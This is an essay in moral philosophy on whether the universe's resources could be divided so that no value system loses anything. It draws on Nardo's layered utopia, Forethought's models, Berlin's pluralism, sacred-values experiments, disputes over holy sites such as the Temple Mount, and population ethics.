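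A view that puts a ceiling on value can still be hard to satisfy. Some people would apply the ceiling to the universe as a whole, including any alien civilisations beyond humanity's reach. Humanity could then add only a tiny fraction to the total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. Suppose the rest of the universe has already reached half the ceiling on the curve above, and holds a million times as much good as humanity could ever add. Humanity's last galaxy would then add only about a millionth less than its first. People who hold this view would want more galaxies almost as steadily as total utilitarians do.

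So the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. How people combine good and bad then matters. Suppose a large future has ten star systems of good lives and one of equally bad lives, while a small future has five systems of good lives and no bad ones. To compare them, people can subtract the bad from the good and then apply the curve, which Forethought calls joint aggregation, or they can apply the curve to the good and the bad separately and then combine the results.

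| Method | Large future (10 good, 1 bad) | Small future (5 good, 0 bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 9/10 = 90% | 5/6 ≈ 83% |
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 41% | 5/6 ≈ 83% |

Forethought finds the separate method more natural, but it is extremely demanding. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars, and one star's worth of bad lives would keep the future from being mostly great. A share of the galaxies cannot by itself satisfy people who count this way, because bad lives in anyone's share reduce the total.

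The joint method is much more easygoing, but it has odd results. If millions of galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, the future as a whole would be no better than extinction, and adding a single common-sense utopia around one more star would make it mostly great.

Forethought concludes that the correct view is unlikely to be easygoing. That matters less for the no-loss requirement, which applies to all the views people hold, correct or not. Forethought also thinks that cosmic-scale values are very unusual today, which suggests that most people would be content with a small part of the universe.

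### One linear view and one easygoing view

Suppose the common-sense side's score follows the curve n/(n + 1), and the utilitarians' score is their share of the 10²² stars. The table gives the fraction by which each side falls short of its best possible score.

| Stars kept by the common-sense side | Common-sense shortfall | Utilitarian shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10²² |
| 99 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10²⁰ |
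| One average galaxy (about 5 × 10¹¹) | about 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 20 billion |
| Half of all stars | almost none | 1 in 2 |

The planners have plenty of room for error, because giving the common-sense side anything from nine stars to a tenth of the universe leaves both sides with at least 90% of what they could have had. This calculation works as long as one side needs few resources to be satisfied. Unlike the earlier one with near and distant resources, it doesn't assume that either side prefers particular stars.

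The division would still work even if humanity could reach far fewer galaxies. Nardo cites an estimate by Robin Hanson and colleagues that humanity would meet expanding alien civilisations after 200 million to 2 billion years, and would by then control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Nardo worries that this might not be enough even for mundane values. But if mundane values need resources only on a human scale, 100,000 galaxies is plenty, and the utilitarians would lose one galaxy in 100,000 by leaving out the Milky Way.

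These are all fractions, so they don't resolve Häggström's objection that a tiny fraction can be an enormous loss in absolute terms. Planners could make the utilitarians' loss about five billion times smaller by giving the common-sense side 99 stars instead of a galaxy. The common-sense side would then lose about 1% of its possible value.

### Two linear views

Two groups with linear views might want the same galaxies, one to fill them with hedonium and the other to preserve them as wilderness. An equal division would leave each group with half of its best score. Trade could not improve on this, because every galaxy is worth as much to one group as to the other.

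The more groups there are to divide resources among, the less of what it wants each group gets. In a footnote, Nardo lists 23 pure substances that each maximise one ideal, including hedonium for pleasure, kalionium for beauty and sophonium for wisdom. If 23 groups each wanted all the distant galaxies for a different substance and divided the galaxies equally, each group would get about 4% of what it wanted.

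Some linear views conflict less than this because their holders want different things from the universe. Forethought mentions groups that differ in the kinds of star system they want, the locations they prefer, their patience, or the risk they accept. Suppose one group wants as many people as possible living on Earth-like planets, while another can run its computers around any star. If a fifth of the stars have suitable planets, the planet group can take those and reach 100% of its best score, while the computer group takes the rest and reaches 80%.

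Two groups might also share galaxies instead of dividing them. Forethought calls something that has value on two views at once a "hybrid good". For example, hedonists who care only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members were both very blissful and very wise. If each group gets more than 50% of its best score from the shared society, both do better than they would with half the galaxies each. To come close to the no-loss requirement, each would need something like 90%.

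Forethought doubts that the same resources can often serve two linear views well, because each view's most efficient way to produce value is likely to be very specific. Suppose a computer the size of a sugar cube produces the most bliss for its size, and making the mind inside it wise as well takes twice as much matter. If every mind were made wise, hedonists would get half as much bliss from the same galaxies, which is no better for them than dividing the galaxies equally.

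Similar values can make a compromise harder. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, though her values seem closer to his. Claudia may not mind whom Annie worships as long as the forests are safe, whereas nobody can worship both gods in a single act.

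### How many people would want the galaxies?

Few people want galaxies now, but that could change as people become richer. Forethought argues that people with enormous wealth would soon satisfy their ordinary wants and then spend mostly on whatever they still wanted more of. Their motives need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or build more and more shrines to themselves.

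Billionaires today offer weak evidence that great wealth doesn't make people spend mostly on others. By Forethought's figures, they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would be one in 100 of the people who wanted as many galaxies as possible. Suppose again that everyone starts with an equal share, and that the people who need little sell their galaxies evenly to those who want more. The altruists' share would rise from 0.1% of the galaxies to 1%, compared with nearly all of them in the earlier example, where they had no rivals.

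The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even if it were far too pessimistic, total utilitarians would have a great deal to mourn. They would lose half the galaxies if they had to share equally with just one rival group of the same size. The altruists would also still have to agree on what to do with their share. Two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently, and Forethought expects such disagreements to persist if there are no objective moral facts to settle them.

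### What readers of the essay objected

In the comments under Nardo's essay, one reader liked the principle but doubted that people's values fit together so neatly. Nardo replied that the values people actually hold do fit together, though they might not have. For example, some people think nature is full of horrible suffering and might want to abolish it on Earth. But Nardo said these people typically think on a cosmic scale, so they would care far more about what happens in distant galaxies.

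The reader answered that, if people had unlimited power, their values would diverge much further than this, and that the proposed utopia "throws away >90% of the value in the universe for no reason". Dividing space into layers could easily cause a loss on that scale. Nardo doesn't specify the layers' thickness, but if they were equally thick and galaxies were evenly spread through them, Level 0 would have only 0.1% of the galaxies, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Level 8, which is the goal of many utilitarians, would have about 22%, and Level 9 about 27%. If the other layers are worth almost nothing by comparison with Level 8, these utilitarians would lose about 78% of the possible value. They would lose about 90% if all ten layers had the same number of galaxies.

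Planners could make the inner layers much thinner, since the people there need so little. But this would not settle how to divide the rest among Levels 7, 8 and 9. Nardo's reply explains why people who think on a cosmic scale might leave Earth alone, but they would still have to compete with one another for the distant galaxies.

Another reader thought the essay had misidentified the main division. On this view, whether people care about one place and time or about the whole universe matters much more than whether their values are familiar or strange. Combining the two distinctions gives four groups.

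| | Care mainly about what is near Earth | Care about the whole universe |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar lives** | People who want ordinary life on Earth to continue | People who want as many happy, recognisable descendants of humans as possible |
| **Strange lives** | Cyborgs who want to live near the historical Earth | People who want galaxies of hedonium |

A cosmos that becomes stranger with distance suits the people who want ordinary life on Earth and the people who want galaxies of hedonium. It does less for the other two groups. Those who want vast numbers of recognisable people have a linear view, and they compete with the hedonium group for the same distant galaxies. The reader expected many people to care about happy beings on this scale, and to object strongly if most of the universe's computing power went to a Level 9 with nobody in it. The reader would therefore divide the distant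 region among many competing values, but then people with linear views would again each get only a fraction of what they want.

Near Earth, the conflict is between people who want ordinary neighbours and people who want to live forever or have mechanical bodies. A third reader asked whether the second group would have to leave Earth. Nardo thought this was a plausible result of bargaining, but added that nobody would have to leave if people with mundane values turned out not to mind such neighbours.

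Another suggestion in the same exchange is that everyone could stay on Earth and also have millions of copies in space. People might then agree that the copies on Earth would remain traditional humans, which would restrict only about a billionth of each person's copies. This could satisfy someone who wants to be a cyborg and doesn't care where. It would not help a cyborg who wants to live near the historical Earth, because only the copies elsewhere would have mechanical bodies.

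## Which conflicts of value survive any division?

Extra galaxies can't help the cyborg who wants to live near the historical Earth, because there is only one. Isaiah Berlin thought some conflicts go deeper than this. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal", an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988, he argued that some great goods cannot live together, so people have to choose between them, and "every choice may entail an irreparable loss". If he was right, perhaps no future could leave every value system with nothing to mourn. But Berlin made both a logical claim and a historical claim, and having room for everyone would affect them differently.

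### Goods that cannot live together

Berlin came to his view by reading Machiavelli, who thought that a state like the Roman Republic needed proud, forceful citizens, and that such people would trample Christians who practised humility. Machiavelli didn't condemn the Christian virtues, but he thought nobody could combine the two moralities, and he left his readers to choose between them. Berlin saw similar conflicts between justice and mercy, liberty and equality, and spontaneity and careful planning. He thought all of these were real goods, and that people could understand and admire an ideal without living by it.

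Berlin's logical claim is that a world where all good things coexist is incoherent, even as an ideal. If someone promised a future in which strict justice never conflicts with mercy, he would reply that they had changed the meaning of the words. Bernard Williams endorsed this view in *Conflicts of values* and concluded that nobody can conceive of all conflict between values ending without some value being lost.

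Dividing the universe avoids some of these conflicts. Romans and Christians could have a planet each, and both ideals would then exist in full, though never in the same city. Other conflicts on Berlin's list depend partly on scarcity. He says governments may have to curtail liberty to feed the hungry and shelter the homeless, but they would have less reason to do so if everyone had plenty of food and housing.

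The conflicts that survive any division concern a particular person, place or act. If a judge pardons a thief, strict justice has not been done in that case, even if courts on other planets punish every thief. Berlin also wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", and giving the wolves their own planet would not satisfy them if they want lambs.

The philosopher Wade Roberts applies Berlin's argument to utopias built on technology. Roberts argues in *Technocracy and Organization* that more resources could settle disputes that come from scarcity, as long as population and demand don't grow too. But more resources wouldn't settle the dispute over abortion, because people who think that abortion kills a person will object to it whichever planet it happens on.

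Berlin's historical claim is that every solution creates new problems. Children get the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for, forget the old hardships, and face new difficulties that the solutions caused. Abundance wouldn't prevent this, since it would be another solution with unpredictable consequences. But the historical claim is a weaker objection to the no-loss requirement than his logical one. It generalises from past societies, and Berlin allows that people may solve each new problem in turn. A settlement could satisfy every view people held when they made it, even if their grandchildren came to want something else.

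Berlin also thought it dangerous to pursue perfect harmony. People who believe it is possible, he argued, will accept any sacrifice to achieve it, and he attributed this belief to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao. This objection applies less to the no-loss requirement than to most utopian ideals, because the requirement also counts the losses of the people a revolutionary would sacrifice. Berlin recommended compromises in which people accept somewhat less of one good to keep some of another, and he warned against exaggerating how far values conflict.

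### A single hill in Jerusalem

One exception Nardo accepts to the principle is the contested hill that Muslims call Haram al-Sharif and Jews call the Temple Mount. Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock stand there. The Jewish name refers to the two ancient Temples that stood there, and some Jews want to build a third.

At about 35 acres, the compound may be large enough to share, but Breger (2021) observes that many people on both sides see anything less than absolute sovereignty over a place as nothing. Some religious people feel that sacred ground stops being sacred if the other side even sets foot on it.

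Suppose each side scores 1 if it controls the whole hill and 0 otherwise. Dividing the hill equally then gives both sides 0. This isn't Pareto efficient, because giving one side the whole hill would help that side and leave the other no worse off.

One such site is in Ayodhya, India, which many Hindus revere as the birthplace of the god Rama. In 1992 a crowd demolished the sixteenth-century mosque that stood there. In 2010 a high court divided the land among two Hindu claimants and one Muslim claimant. Both Hindu and Muslim parties appealed, and in 2019 the Supreme Court awarded the whole site for a temple and ordered the government to give Muslims five acres elsewhere as a substitute.

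*Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* draws on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion to offer a more optimistic view of whether sacred land can be divided. If people make land sacred, they may also be able to reinterpret what its sacredness requires.

Jewish beliefs about the Temple Mount give this some support. After Israel captured the Old City in 1967, leading rabbis ruled that Jews should not walk anywhere on the Mount, because they might enter its holiest part while ritually impure. Many of the Jews who accept this ruling also believe that rebuilding the Temple must wait for the messiah. They mourn the Temple with a fast every summer, but their faith doesn't require anyone to remove the mosque. Their loss is real by their own standards, and no human planner could repair it.

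### Harm in the other side's share

Two groups can also conflict without wanting the same place. The critic Nardo was replying to imagined one person who sees the natural world as a hell of suffering, and another who thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be a kind of torture for everyone in it. By each person's standards, the other's utopia is worse than nothing. Their values are cross-regarding, meaning that each can be helped or harmed by what happens in the other's share.

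A simple model shows when division fails. Two parties divide all the available resources, and party i's score is:

U_i = s_i − k·s_j

Here s_i is the party's own share, s_j is the other party's, and k is the harm the party sees in each unit of the other's share relative to the good it sees in a unit of its own. If nobody builds anything, both parties score 0. If each gets half, each scores (1 − k)/2.

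| Harm (k) | Score for each side at equal division | Shares for one side that leave both no worse off than if nothing were built |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% to 67% |
| 1 | 0 | only 50% |
| 2 | −0.5 | none |

When k is greater than 1, both sides would rather have nothing built than divide the resources equally. Unequal shares also leave at least one side worse off than if nothing were built, because the two scores add up to (1 − k)(s_1 + s_2), which is below zero whenever anyone builds anything.

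Each side's best possible score is 1, which it gets by taking everything. An empty universe prevents what each side most fears but gives it nothing it hoped for, so both fall exactly 1 short. Any other outcome leaves at least one side further short. Minimax regret picks the future with the smallest maximum shortfall, so it would leave the universe empty.

The two sides may also differ in how much they mind each other. If k_1 is the harm the first side sees in the second side's share, and k_2 is the harm the second sees in the first's, both can do better than nothing only if k_1 × k_2 is less than 1. Suppose k_1 is 4 and k_2 is 0.1. A division then works only if the first side gets between 80% and 91% of the resources. Because the less tolerant side has to get most of the resources, each side has a reason to appear less tolerant than it is. Whether such meddlesome demands deserve any weight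 is a separate question.

An intense objection matters little if the other side needs only a tiny share. Suppose people who love wild nature keep one galaxy out of 20 billion, and people who hate the suffering of wild animals get the rest. Even if k is 1,000 for the second group, the harm they see in that one galaxy is a 20-millionth of their best score. This supports Nardo's reply that such people would mostly care about distant galaxies.

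That reply doesn't work for a view that scores −1 if there is any suffering on Earth and 0 otherwise. Nardo mentions this view, admits to having no good answer to it, and thinks it is rare. But many moral prohibitions have a similar structure. For example, no division of the galaxies satisfies both slaveholders and an opponent of slavery who wants it to occur nowhere. If people keep slaves in even 0.01% of the galaxies, she has a great deal to mourn, and if nobody may keep slaves, the slaveholders lose what they want.

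Few people would grieve for the slaveholders, but the same conflict can arise over much less harmful practices. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people might ban things that mean little to them but a great deal to a minority. Suppose most people dislike the noise of a minority's religious festival and ban it on every planet. The minority loses its festival so that the majority can have a little more quiet. If the majority only wanted quiet where they lived, they could have let the festival continue elsewhere.

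People sometimes settle these conflicts by trading. Forethought gives the examples of paying to free a caged bird and buying a piece of the Amazon to stop anyone clearing it. Or one person might agree to start recycling if another stops littering, so that both think the world has improved. In the model, two sides that each see a harm of 2 in the other's share could agree to leave everything empty, which would raise both scores from −0.5 to 0. But such deals require people to weigh what they care about against other things, and some refuse.

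### When payment makes things worse

Psychologists call a value sacred when people will not trade it for material gain. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people react when offered such a trade. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issues studied. Some went further and rejected any trade-off, however much their people would gain. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

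The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to hear each version of a hypothetical peace deal: the basic deal alone, the deal with a material benefit added, or the deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. The table gives one set of deals for each group.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
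| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |

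The added benefit reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, as an economist might expect, but it increased anger and support for violence among absolutists. In some versions the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of attack, and absolutists still reacted badly.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. In the settlers' deal, Israel would take in no refugees either way, so the Palestinians' concession changed nothing material, but it cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter. After Israeli concessions, the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students fell by about half, as did the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. If half of a group had reacted that way before, halving the odds would reduce that share to about a third.

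The concessions didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so greater optimism about peace probably doesn't explain their softer response. Ginges and colleagues cite an interview in which the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad asked Israel to apologize for 1948 and was willing, after an apology, to talk about negotiating over the right of return.

Nobody in the experiment had to give up land or accept money, and people may behave differently when an offer is real. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction, but the average drop in settlers' support for violence still narrowly missed statistical significance. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American undergraduates, had suggested that people give up supposedly sacred values fairly easily. Ginges and colleagues chose participants and issues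 from a real conflict partly to test that conclusion.

In a piece from the Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers, says his team has also found backfire effects among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Some of the values, such as Iran's right to a nuclear capability, had no religious origin, according to an extract in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). These results suggest the pattern isn't limited to one conflict, but they come from the same team, so they are weaker evidence than independent replications would be.

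Later work repeats the claim more cautiously. *What Sustains Wars* warns that buying off committed fighters could well backfire, but accepts that cost-benefit calculations may also matter in these conflicts. Some brain-imaging studies found less activity in regions associated with such calculations when people considered fighting and dying for sacred values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that the participants in this research were chosen for their extreme ideologies, so the results may not apply to most people.

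If the pattern holds, pilgrims who might have argued calmly about damming the holy river could be insulted when the engineers offer them long lives and copies of the river. An apology, or a concession over something the engineers held sacred, might calm the pilgrims more, but the dam would still flood their shrines.

The experiments also raise a problem for the no-loss requirement. Ginges and colleagues predicted that people would more readily accept losing something sacred if their adversary suffered a similar loss, and the results fit that prediction. A settlement that gives both sides something to mourn may therefore be easier to accept than one that does so for only one side, even though it contains an extra loss.

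### Lotteries and taking turns

If neither side will sell, they could toss a coin for control of everything. In the model of cross-regarding values, each side then has an equal chance of scoring 1 or −k, so its expected score is (1 − k)/2, the same as with equal division. Taking turns gives the same average score if each side controls everything for half the time. Neither method reduces the harm that each side sees in what the other does.

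A lottery looks better for the hill, where half the site is worth nothing to either side. Each side would expect 0.5 from a coin toss and 0 from division. But after the toss, one side has lost its holiest place, and many people would think it blasphemous to gamble with it at all. The Book of Joshua contains a precedent, in which the tribes of Israel divide the land by lot and treat the result as God's decision. Both sides would have to see the coin toss this way, and the losers would have good reason to doubt it.

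Taking turns is closer to what people already do on the hill. In 1967 Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, agreed that the Waqf, an Islamic body that Jordan appoints, would keep running the compound, according to TRT World's *How Israel's Al-Aqsa reopening plan quietly dismantles decades of international law*. Under the informal rules, known as the status quo, non-Muslims could visit at certain hours but not pray.

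Even an hour can matter in such an arrangement. In February 2026 the police extended morning visiting hours for Jews by an hour to make up for afternoon closures during Ramadan. Palestinian officials objected that the change would become permanent. The Times of Israel's *Holy sites reopen in Jerusalem’s Old City after over a month* (2026) reported that the extra hour was still in place in April, after Ramadan had ended, and that the ban on Jewish prayer had fallen away in recent years.

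Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, reports in *57 years after arson at Al-Aqsa* (2026) that Israeli police began that year to allow Jewish prayer texts and group prayer inside the compound. Palestinian and Jordanian authorities saw these further changes as an attempt to change the status quo. The Israeli journalist Sivan Tahel likewise reports in *We Are the Sovereign, on the Temple Mount Too* (2026) that the rules changed over the past year without a government decision or a vote in parliament. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu denies that the status quo has changed.

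A schedule therefore needs someone to enforce it, and the side with more power can gradually change it. But even a schedule that everyone kept would leave losses. The old rules barred Jews from praying at their holiest site, while the new practice means that Muslims who believe the place belongs to Islam alone see others worshipping there. Even the name can matter. When Israel's High Court called the site only the Temple Mount in a decision, without mentioning Al-Aqsa, Mustafa Abu Sway, a senior member of the Waqf, told TRT World that the mosque and Muslims had become invisible.

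Two groups can share an existing building by dividing it and taking turns using the whole. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims both revere the tombs of the patriarchs. After a Jewish settler murdered 29 Muslim worshippers there in 1994, Israel divided the building between the two faiths and gave each the use of the whole building on ten days a year. But groups cannot take turns with different buildings that need the same ground. Building a third Temple on the site of the Dome of the Rock would require destroying the Dome, so Muslims would have no Dome to return to when their turn came.

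### Distance and firewalls

Separation works best for people who mind having certain neighbours. Someone who dislikes immortal cyborgs might see great harm in one next door and none in a billion of them in another galaxy. In the model, k would fall with distance for this person, but it stays the same for someone who thinks that abortion kills a person, or that a fawn's suffering is terrible wherever it happens. One way to tell which kind of objection people have is to ask whether they would still object to another group's way of life if they could never meet or affect it.

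Distance also makes a ban harder to enforce. As the universe expands, very distant galaxies eventually move so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Settlers in such a galaxy could never invade Earth, which would reassure people who want to be left alone. But if those settlers started torturing prisoners, nobody on Earth could stop them or even find out, so people who want torture to end everywhere would have to trust a promise they could never check.

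Nardo wants "firewalls" against news from the outer regions, partly to preserve each region's "genre", so that people who want an ordinary life don't find themselves in science fiction. Firewalls would also stop outsiders from changing the values of people near Earth by making offers, presenting arguments or merely announcing their existence.

Firewalls help with harm that comes from knowing. A composer might lose heart if she learned that minds in another galaxy wrote far better music, and a firewall would let her go on composing. But if a loss can count without anyone knowing of it, firewalls do nothing for people who object to what happens elsewhere. They also block knowledge in the wrong direction for the dispute over nature, because people in the outer regions who hate the suffering of wild animals would still know about the animals on Earth.

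A barrier in both directions would keep the outer regions ignorant too, but it would also keep out the inspectors needed to enforce a ban on torture across the whole universe.

Ignorance is a loss to people who value knowledge. In a short credo from 1994, quoted in Persuasion, Berlin said that the pursuit of truth cannot be fully reconciled with happiness or freedom. He gave the example of someone who learns that they have an incurable disease. Firewalls would sacrifice truth for happiness. If builders filled distant galaxies with strange machines, they would have to hide the machines from every telescope on Earth, perhaps behind a false sky that astronomers would spend their lives studying.

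Nardo suggests that people might be copied at several points in their lives, with one copy staying in the inner region and the other moving outward. The astronomer's outer copy could then learn what is really there, but the copy who stayed would still be studying the false sky. The astronomer could have agreed to this before the firewall went up, if she knew what she would lose, but people born behind it would never get the choice.

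### Changing what people build

Each side could also change what it builds so that the other has less reason to object. In the earlier example, two sides each see a harm of 2 in the other's share, and so score −0.5 at equal division. If each gives up a fifth of the value of its own share to reduce the harm the other sees from 2 to 0.1, each scores 0.8 × ½ − 0.1 × ½, or 0.35. That is better for both than an empty universe, but well below the 1 each could have had alone.

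Forethought's common-sense utopia includes such a compromise, a restored natural world in which animals hardly suffer. People who love forests, birdsong and the sight of deer might give up little by accepting it, and people who hate wild animal suffering would have far less to object to. If the forests took up one planet, or even one galaxy, both groups could come very close to the best future by their own standards.

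People who value nature because nobody controls it lose much more in the compromise. They might want real wolves to hunt real deer, with no one intervening to spare the deer. A forest where the wolves chase machines and every fawn survives would look to them like a theme park, and they would have lost wild nature even though the trees remained.

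## What does the requirement imply in disputes about population?

If no wolf ever kills a deer, someone has to decide how many deer there will be. Planners face the same question about people and any other beings whose lives can go well or badly. Population ethics studies how to compare futures that differ in how many beings live and how good their lives are. Nardo leaves open how to make that comparison, saying only that the layer for the happiest beings would contain whatever satisfies "our mature population ethics". But the rival views disagree about more than that one layer, since on some of them what happens in one region can ruin the whole universe.

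### What each view would mourn

*Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook by Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, describes several views with simple formulas. N is the number of beings and Q is their average welfare, where a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it has a welfare of zero.

On the total view, the best future has the most total welfare, which is the number of people times their average welfare (N × Q). A hundred people at welfare 10 are therefore as good as two hundred at welfare 5. People who hold this view, such as total utilitarians, would mourn unused galaxies, though others might not notice the loss. MacAskill points out that a future could lose most of its potential value without making anyone in it discontented, and that few people today find larger societies intuitively better.

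On the average view, only average wellbeing (Q) matters. People who hold this view would mourn if a vast number of mediocre lives were created, because those lives would lower the average.

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson described the attitude as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Someone with this attitude would mourn harm to existing people but not an empty galaxy, since nobody is there to miss out. Most people think it is bad to create a life of unrelenting torment, so holders of these views usually need a further principle to explain why.

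Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, and on the strictest of them no amount of happiness can make up for it. People who hold these views would mourn any serious suffering, wherever it happened.

Critical-level theories are closer to the total view. Under these theories, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level, such as 5.

Suppose ten billion people on Earth have welfare 100, and settlers in distant galaxies create 10¹⁵ people with welfare 1. The new people's lives are barely worth living, but nobody suffers, and nothing changes on Earth.

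| View | What it counts | Earth only | Earth and the new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 10¹² | about 1.001 × 10¹⁵ |
| Average | Q | 100 | about 1.001 |
| Critical level of 5 | N × (Q − 5) | 9.5 × 10¹¹ | about −4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Person-affecting | Welfare of existing people | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Suffering-focused | Suffering, as a negative number | 0 | 0 |

In this case, no future can be close to the best on both the total and average views. Without the new people, the future has only 0.1% of the total welfare it could have had, and adding them lowers average welfare by 99%.

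The suffering-focused score depends on taking the example literally. The philosopher Simon Knutsson doubts that such lives would be free of suffering. He observes that philosophers who describe lives of low positive welfare in any detail tend to include disorders, a bad start in life or a shortage of resources (Knutsson 2024).

### Why averages resist division

Moving the new people further away would not make the outcome any better on the average view, because the average includes everyone, wherever they live. The ten billion people on Earth would still have excellent lives, but if the best feasible average is 100, settlers could create only about 1.1 billion people at welfare 1 before the average fell below 90.

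MacAskill explains that, at large scales, only linear views are separable. On a separable view, people can divide the universe into parcels and value each one without knowing what the others contain. A total utilitarian can work out how much good a galaxy adds without knowing anything about Earth. Someone who holds the average view can't tell whether one more birth is good without knowing how well everyone else's life goes.

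"Everyone else" may include the dead. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) mention an argument that depends on people whom no present choice can affect. Suppose 10¹⁴ humans and other animals have already lived, with an average welfare of 0. Creating ten billion people at welfare 100 would raise the all-time average to only about 0.01, while creating 10¹⁵ people at welfare 1 would raise it to about 0.91. If planners count past lives, the average view therefore favours the enormous population with low welfare, which it had seemed to reject.

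The view also ranks some terrible futures too highly. If the settlers created a billion people in torment, at welfare −100, the average would fall from 100 to about 82. Creating the 10¹⁵ people whose lives are worth living would lower it to 1.001, so on the average view the settlers should create the tormented people instead. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and it helps explain why few of them accept the average view. Variable-value theories behave like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones, so they face much the same problem once billions of people exist.

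A person might care only about the average in their own region. The pilgrims, for instance, might want life along their river to be as good as possible on average. Division could satisfy that wish. But caring only about the regional average is a different value, and an awkward one, because people could raise that average by sending their unhappiest neighbours to another planet.

The total and average views agree more often if the best way to produce welfare also produces extremely happy individuals. Suppose the resources that would support 10¹⁵ people at welfare 1 could instead support the one enormous mind Nardo imagines, with a welfare of 10¹⁵. Total welfare would stay the same, but average welfare, including Earth's ten billion people, would rise from 1.001 to about 100,100.

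Even then, it would be better on the average view to get rid of Earth's people. If only the giant mind existed, the average would be 10¹⁵, about ten billion times higher. Someone who held this view could still mourn the survival of ordinary humanity, even if every other galaxy were arranged as they wished.

Someone who values each region separately may still object to what happens in other people's regions. People who add up all the suffering in the universe can count it galaxy by galaxy, but they object to suffering in other people's galaxies as much as in their own. On a critical-level theory with a level of 5, each new person at welfare 1 makes the universe worse by 4, wherever that person lives. Supporters of the total view are easier to satisfy with a share of the universe, because other people's regions reduce the total only if life there is bad on balance.

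Person-affecting views are the easiest to confine to one region. If everyone now alive stays near Earth, people who care only about them have no reason to object to how settlers use other galaxies, as long as the settlers don't create miserable lives. That concern would spread as settlers had children, because those children would then be existing people too.

Some critical-level theorists replace the single level with a range, such as 0 to 5. Adding a life within that range makes the world neither better, worse, nor exactly as good as before. Using a range avoids the sadistic conclusion, but it can fail to count real losses. Suppose that creating the 10¹⁵ people at welfare 1 also halved the welfare of everyone on Earth. Adding so many lives within the range would make the comparison so imprecise that the result would not count as worse than Earth alone.

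So a defender of the no-loss requirement shouldn't treat "not worse than before" as "nothing to mourn". It is safer to ask whether any feasible alternative is definitely better. In this case, creating the same new people without harming anyone on Earth would be definitely better.

### Can people who put suffering first accept a populated utopia?

David Pearce, who suggested keeping an island of blissful minds in a universe of utilitronium, is a negative utilitarian. He holds that minimising and preventing suffering is what ultimately matters. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy 2025), an interview marking thirty years since his manifesto of that name, he accepts the label "lexical" for his view. On a lexical view, happiness counts only as a tiebreaker between futures with equal suffering.

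Pearce wants "a sublime future of superhuman bliss", although many people assume that negative utilitarianism favours an empty universe. He argues that negative utilitarians want to remove even boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life isn't everything one dreamed of, so, other things being equal, they should make life as wonderful as possible.

The requirement gives a good reason to fulfil the dreams of people who already have them, but no reason to create new beings, who would feel no disappointment if they never existed. A contented person who wanted nothing more would also not be disappointed to lack intense pleasure. Pearce needs the tiebreaker to explain why a blissful universe is better than an empty one. With it, a populated universe entirely free of suffering would be the best future by his standards.

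The tiebreaker matters only when suffering is equal. Pearce says that negative utilitarians will always walk away from Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the torment of one child. He could not accept Nardo's innermost layer either, because people there would still get toothache and lose their friends, even though it has no factory farms or extreme poverty. Asked whether human-like minds have a place in the future, he answers that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". Pearce and people who love ordinary life would each find a loss to mourn in the other's utopia.

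He also thinks non-existence would have been better than the suffering that evolution has produced. That suffering has already happened, so no future can remove the loss, and it does not count against one feasible future more than another.

Ajantaival (2022) discusses a broader family of minimalist views, on which the best outcome has the least of something bad, but covers only those that judge outcomes by what beings experience. On these views, an empty world is perfect because it has no troubles. A world full of completely untroubled lives is equally perfect, and people with other value systems would like it much better. Minimalists could therefore accept such a populated world without any loss.

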